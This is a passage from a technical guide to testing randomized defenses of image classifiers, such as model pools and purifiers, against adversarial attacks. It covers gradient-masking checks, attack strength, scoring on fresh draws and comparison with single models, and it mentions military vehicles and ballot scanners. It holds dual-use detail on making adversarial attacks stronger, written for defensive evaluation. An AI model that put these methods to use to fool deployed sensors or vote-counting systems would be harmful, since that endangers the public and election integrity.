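Evaluators who control the seed can check the system's randomness. If the same seed and image produce two different answers, the system contains randomness that the vendor has not described. Evaluators can also compare the actual distribution with the stated one. If the vendor says the system picks one of ten networks with equal probability, each should come up about 1,000 times in 10,000 draws, with a standard deviation of 30. A network that comes up 1,150 times is five standard deviations above the expected count, and an attacker could exploit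 the bias.

### Step 3: Check for the warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of bad gradients rather than because the model is robust. None of them could occur if the attack were working properly, so each can serve as a check.

| Warning sign | Why a sound attack rules it out | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | An iterative attack has everything a one-step attack has, and more steps | Run both with the same number of draws per step |
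| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | A white-box attacker can use any black-box attack | Look for images that only transfer or query attacks can break |
| Unbounded attacks fall short of 100% success | The attacker could replace the whole image | Allow changes of 0.5 per pixel value |
| Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss | The gradient attack should find them more easily | Classify 100,000 random points around each image |
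| Larger changes do not raise the success rate | A larger limit includes every smaller change | Repeat the attack at 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32/255 |

Changing each pixel value by at most 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale is enough to turn any image into the same plain gray. With ten equally common classes, a model's average accuracy on these gray images is 10%, whether or not its answers are random. An unbounded attack that leaves accuracy above 10% is therefore not working properly.

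Comparing black-box and white-box attacks suggested that thermometer encoding, a 2018 defense that converts each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, was weaker than its white-box results implied. In its designers' tests, an adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% under a black-box attack that used images made against another model. Athalye and colleagues later reduced its accuracy to 30% by using better gradients.

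Evaluators should also run these checks on the fixed model they use for comparison, because gradient masking can occur without any defense. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary networks to recognize filled-in bubbles on ballots and found that standard white-box attacks failed on three of them, even with no limit on how much the images could be changed. Numerical instability had turned the gradients into zeros, and a different loss function fixed the problem.

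Randomness makes two of the checks unreliable, because it causes chance errors at random points and confuses attacks that rely on queries. In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* named randomized models as the most common kind of model that defeats gradient-free attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* found the query-based Square Attack weaker than gradient attacks on its randomized defense and took this as confirmation that the gradients were sound, but the noise may have hampered Square Attack. The paper's other checks, with 1,000 attack steps and with ten random restarts, are better evidence.

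Evaluators can avoid this problem by running both checks on the fixed-seed version. Lucas and colleagues suggest that if a black-box attack does better once the seed is fixed, the randomness may have been hiding a weakness.

Athalye and colleagues caution that their signs of gradient masking may not catch every case. A defense that shows none of them still needs the more demanding tests.

### Step 4: Strengthen the attack until accuracy stops falling

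Evaluators should use exact gradients wherever they exist. Du and colleagues tested an energy-based purifier that kept 49.8% accuracy when attacked with BPDA's approximate gradients and 6.1% when attacked with exact ones. They also confirmed that their memory-saving method reproduced ordinary gradients to about one part in a million. A tester without a reference gradient can fix the random seed, change one pixel slightly, and check whether the loss changes as the gradient predicts.

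The test must then increase the number of steps, draws per step (K) and restarts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the steps to check that the attack's success rate doesn't rise, and reports that ten random starting points are usually effective. On standard image tests at 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though attacks on some defenses have needed a million.

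No default value of K, the number of random draws, is safe. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) tested a defense that sends each input along a random path through the network, and found no significant gain beyond ten draws. But in the *DRIFT* tests, robust accuracy was still falling at 20. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) calls for at least 50 draws against stochastic defenses, which is a reasonable minimum but does not replace checking convergence.

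Two of Pintor and colleagues' automatic indicators help choose the settings. The first measures the loss at 100 points very close to the image and flags the gradient as unreliable if the loss differs by 10% or more on average. The second flags an attack as unfinished if the loss improved by at least 1% of its total range over the last ten steps. A randomized defense will often fail the first check on a single draw, but averaging over K draws reduces the random variation by a factor of √K. If the loss varies by 60% with one draw, 36 draws should reduce this to about 10%, so 36 is a starting value for K.

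Suppose a vendor reports 62% robust accuracy on 500 images under plain PGD, with 20 steps and one draw per step. The evaluators switch to exact gradients and 200 steps, then raise K, the number of draws per step. These figures are invented.

| Model and attack | Images still correct, of 500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized defense, plain PGD | 310 | 62% |
| Randomized defense, K = 1 | 205 | 41% |
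| Randomized defense, K = 10 | 110 | 22% |
| Randomized defense, K = 40 | 75 | 15% |
| Randomized defense, K = 160 | 70 | 14% |
| Best single fixed model, exact gradients | 75 | 15% |

Raising K from 40 to 160 makes the defense fail on only five more images, so the attack has nearly converged in K. The evaluators would still have to double the steps and add restarts. An evaluator who stopped at K = 10 would have found a gain of seven points over the fixed model. This is almost three times the standard error of the difference, about 2.4 points, so an ordinary significance test would have confirmed the gain. But the standard error only accounts for luck in the choice of images, not for the weakness of the attack.

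Before relying on a failed attack as evidence, evaluators should run the same code on a defense that others have already broken, such as random resizing. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new product is not evidence that the product is robust. They should also count an image as broken if any of their attacks breaks it. Two attacks that each leave 40% of the images intact may together leave far fewer if they succeed on different images.

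### Step 5: Attack every part of a pool

If the defense draws from a pool of models, evaluators should first attack each model separately. This identifies the best single model, which the whole pool has to beat in step 7, and any weak model that makes the pool less robust.

They should then attack all the models jointly, once with averaged gradients and once with an attack such as ARC, which works through the models one at a time.

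Finally, evaluators should give the attacker some of the models and test the attacker's images on the others. A pool of ten has 45 pairs and 252 groups of five, so a random sample of groups is enough. The result shows how many units an enemy has to capture before the rest of the fleet becomes vulnerable, and the vendor should include that number in its claim.

If the vendor retrains the models on each vehicle or replaces them regularly, evaluators can train their own pool of models with the vendor's procedure, attack it, and test the resulting images on the delivered pool. Song and colleagues did not run this test.

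### Step 6: Score the finished images on fresh draws

An attack that stops at the first wrong label may have succeeded only through a lucky random draw. Counting that success is unfair to the vendor, but testing on the unfinished image can make the defense look stronger to the buyer than it is, because more steps might have strengthened the attack. Du and colleagues plotted an example in which the loss at the first misclassification was much lower than the level it later settled at.

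Pintor and colleagues found a different fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries. The code returns the last image even if an earlier one fooled the model. They recommend returning the best image instead, which is right for a fixed model. With a randomized defense, the image that looks best may only have had the luckiest random draw. Evaluators should therefore save several candidates, choose among them with one set of draws, and score the chosen image with a new set.

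The 50 fresh purifications that Du and colleagues used may not be enough for every defense. *Stochastic Security* used about 150 to get stable results for its own defense. Scoring saved images takes much less time than making them. For an energy-based purifier, Du and colleagues needed 27 seconds per image for scoring, compared with 13 minutes for the full attack.

The scoring rule has to match the claim, because the same image can pass one rule and fail another. The example in the table is an altered image that the model misclassifies on 30% of independent draws.

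| What the attacker needs | When the image counts as robust | Chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer in ten looks | All ten answers are right | 3% |
| A wrong majority over 50 draws | Most of the 50 answers are right | Over 99% |
| Ten wrong answers in a row | At least one of ten answers is right | Over 99.9% |

If the system takes a vote before it answers, one draw in this table means one complete vote.

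Establishing a low failure rate takes many draws. If a system fails on 1% of draws, the chance of no failure in 300 draws is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 draws without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that image is below about 1%. In general, n draws without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

Repeated looks make the requirement much stricter. To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over 100 independent looks, the system can fail on at most about one draw in 10,000. Showing this takes about 30,000 draws without a failure. If one draw fails, evaluators need about 47,000 draws in total to support the same limit.

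At 2,000 passes a second, 30,000 draws take 15 seconds per image. For a purifier that handles 20 images a second, they take 25 minutes per image, or more than a day for the 70 images that survived in the example. Each limit applies to one image at 95% confidence, so a few of the 70 limits could be wrong. Extra draws do not make up for having few images, because they only reduce the uncertainty about the images already in the test.

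When evaluators control the seed, they can search directly for bad draws, which is more efficient than waiting for a rare failure. If the pool of models is small, they can try every one.

### Step 7: Compare with the fixed-seed version and the best single model

Lucas and colleagues recommend evaluating a deterministic version of any randomized defense alongside the defense itself. Testing with a fixed seed helps evaluators find out where the protection comes from. Comparing the defense with the best single model that fits on the same hardware shows whether the buyer needs the defense at all. That model should be trained with the same care as the defense, including adversarial training if the vendor can do it.

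If the fixed-seed version is as robust as the randomized one and both beat the single model, the added robustness comes from some other part of the defense, such as the denoising in a purifier. If the randomized version beats both the fixed-seed version and the single model, either keeping the next draw secret helps or the attack is still too weak. Liu and Wei argue that EOT resembles a transfer attack between random draws, which is a reason to suspect a weak attack first.

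Evaluators can test the attack by letting the defense alternate among k seeds that the attacker knows. Let F be the accuracy of the fixed-seed version under attack and C its accuracy on unaltered images. As with DiffPure's alternating noise patterns, the attacker can always settle for one seed, so a good attack should leave an accuracy of at most about

(F + (k − 1) × C) / k

If F is 20% and C is 90%, the limit is 55% for two seeds and 73% for four. An attack that leaves accuracy above the limit is too weak.

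Randomness then earns credit if the defense meets four conditions:

1. It meets the written claim on fresh draws, including the claimed accuracy on unaltered images.
2. It shows none of the warning signs from step 3.
3. Quadrupling K, doubling the steps and adding restarts each lower its accuracy by no more than one point.
4. Its accuracy under attack exceeds that of the best single model and, unless another part of the defense explains the gain, that of the fixed-seed version. In each case the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above zero.

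In the invented example, the randomized defense has 14% accuracy and the single model 15%, each with a standard error near 1.6 points. Since the evaluators used the same 500 images for both, they can count the images on which the two disagree. Suppose the randomized defense is right and the single model wrong on 20 images, and the reverse is true on 25. The difference in accuracy is then −1 point, with a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% interval from −3.6 to +1.6. The evaluators therefore don't credit the randomness with any improvement, and they reach this decision without using the vendor's 62%.

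Small gains take more images to detect than large ones. Dbouk and Shanbhag's specially trained ensemble gained 3.4 points over a single network. If two systems disagree on 9% of images, as in the example, a test needs about 780 images for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gain. A vendor who expects a gain of this size should ask for a larger test in advance.

### Step 8: Test again when the randomness changes

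The test result covers one pool and one distribution. A new network, different drawing probabilities, a different noise level, or a shorter denoising chain for new hardware produces a different defense, even if the product's name stays the same.

Evaluators can start a re-test with little effort by running the saved images from the last test through the new version. If the old images still work, the new version has failed and the evaluators can stop. If they no longer work, this shows little, because an attacker would also make new ones, so the evaluators have to attack again from step 3.

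A defense that generates new pools in the field changes too often for this. Evaluators can instead use the same procedure to generate a random sample of pools and test each one. If 59 pools all pass, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the pools the procedure generates would fail. If the procedure or its training data changes, they need to test a new sample.

### The cost of the test

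The largest attack in the example runs 200 steps with 160 draws each, and every gradient takes two passes. That makes 64,000 passes per image, or about four and a half hours for 500 images at 2,000 passes a second. Ten restarts would take just under two days on one machine, which is acceptable for equipment that may stay in service for years.

Purifiers are a harder case. Du and colleagues needed nine days to run one DiffPure experiment with 510 images and 20 draws per step on workstations with small graphics cards. Using 160 draws per step would take roughly eight times as long.

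Evaluators need just one successful attack to reject a defense, so they can begin with 100 images and low attack settings, and stop as soon as accuracy falls to that of the single model. Only defenses that still look better need the settings that take more computation. If nobody has enough computation to finish the test, the buyer has no measurement and should still give the randomness no credit. The guidelines note that few realistic attackers could compute 100 attack steps but not 1,000.

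### Vendors' secrets

If a vendor objects to handing over weights and code, evaluators can work on its premises or in a government laboratory, under a contract that restricts what they can take away. If the vendor refuses that too, it could offer an interface that accepts an image and a seed and returns the gradient. Evaluators would then have to check the gradients against the effects of small pixel changes, as in step 4, because a faulty interface would make the defense look stronger than it is.

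The US voluntary guidelines for voting systems are a civilian precedent for disclosure. Mahmood and colleagues note that the guidelines require vendors to publish how their machines decide whether a voter has marked a bubble, which makes white-box attacks realistic. But when they wrote in 2025, no manufacturer had yet certified a ballot tabulator to that version of the guidelines, so the precedent is more a written rule than an established practice.

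If the protection disappears once evaluators read the code, it will also disappear when an enemy captures a unit.

### Whether white-box tests are too harsh

The objection that real enemies are weaker than white-box testers is partly right. Mahmood and colleagues printed their attacks on paper ballots and scanned them, which drastically weakened the adversarial signal. An enemy who has to paint a vehicle and wait for a sensor to see it faces a similar loss of signal. A robust accuracy of 14% in a digital white-box test therefore does not mean that an enemy will fool the system 86% of the time.

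A test that is too hard for both systems can still show the buyer whether randomness adds anything, because the fixed model faces the same attacker. The exception is a test that drives the accuracy of both to zero, in which case the evaluators should repeat the comparison with changes small enough to leave some accuracy. Attacks with low success rates can also matter. In the ballot study, some printed attacks still worked well enough to affect close races, and a 5% success rate can change the outcome of some elections.

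The guidelines also point out that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse, so a vendor who passes the white-box test doesn't need a second one for weaker attackers. However, the comparison doesn't capture how a little noise can slow down an attacker who can only submit queries.

### Partial credit for a black-box result

A buyer could give limited credit for that benefit if the model runs on a server that the enemy cannot capture and the vendor tests it against attackers who average repeated answers. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* provides a useful test format. Its attackers averaged five or ten answers per comparison, once with the usual total of 1,000 queries and once with five or ten times as many. Averaging weakened the randomized defenses even with the usual total, though noise inside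 the network still performed best. Evaluators should add transfer attacks from a surrogate trained on similar data, since noise on the answers does not stop an image that already fools the model.

Randomness should be credited as extra queries for the attacker, not as robust accuracy. For the logit scaling tested by Dashtbani and colleagues, the credit would be roughly 5 to 19 times as many queries as without a defense. How much this helps depends on the service. If an account can submit 1,000 images a day, an attack that needs 2,200 queries takes three days instead of a few hours. That delay helps only if someone is monitoring for the attack.

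The buyer should also compare the defense with a service that returns only the label, and credit the randomness only for what it adds beyond that. This credit should end if the weights leak or the operator moves the model onto equipment in the field. For a system that goes on a vehicle, the test report can include a black-box result as information, but the buyer should give the randomness no credit until it passes the white-box comparison.
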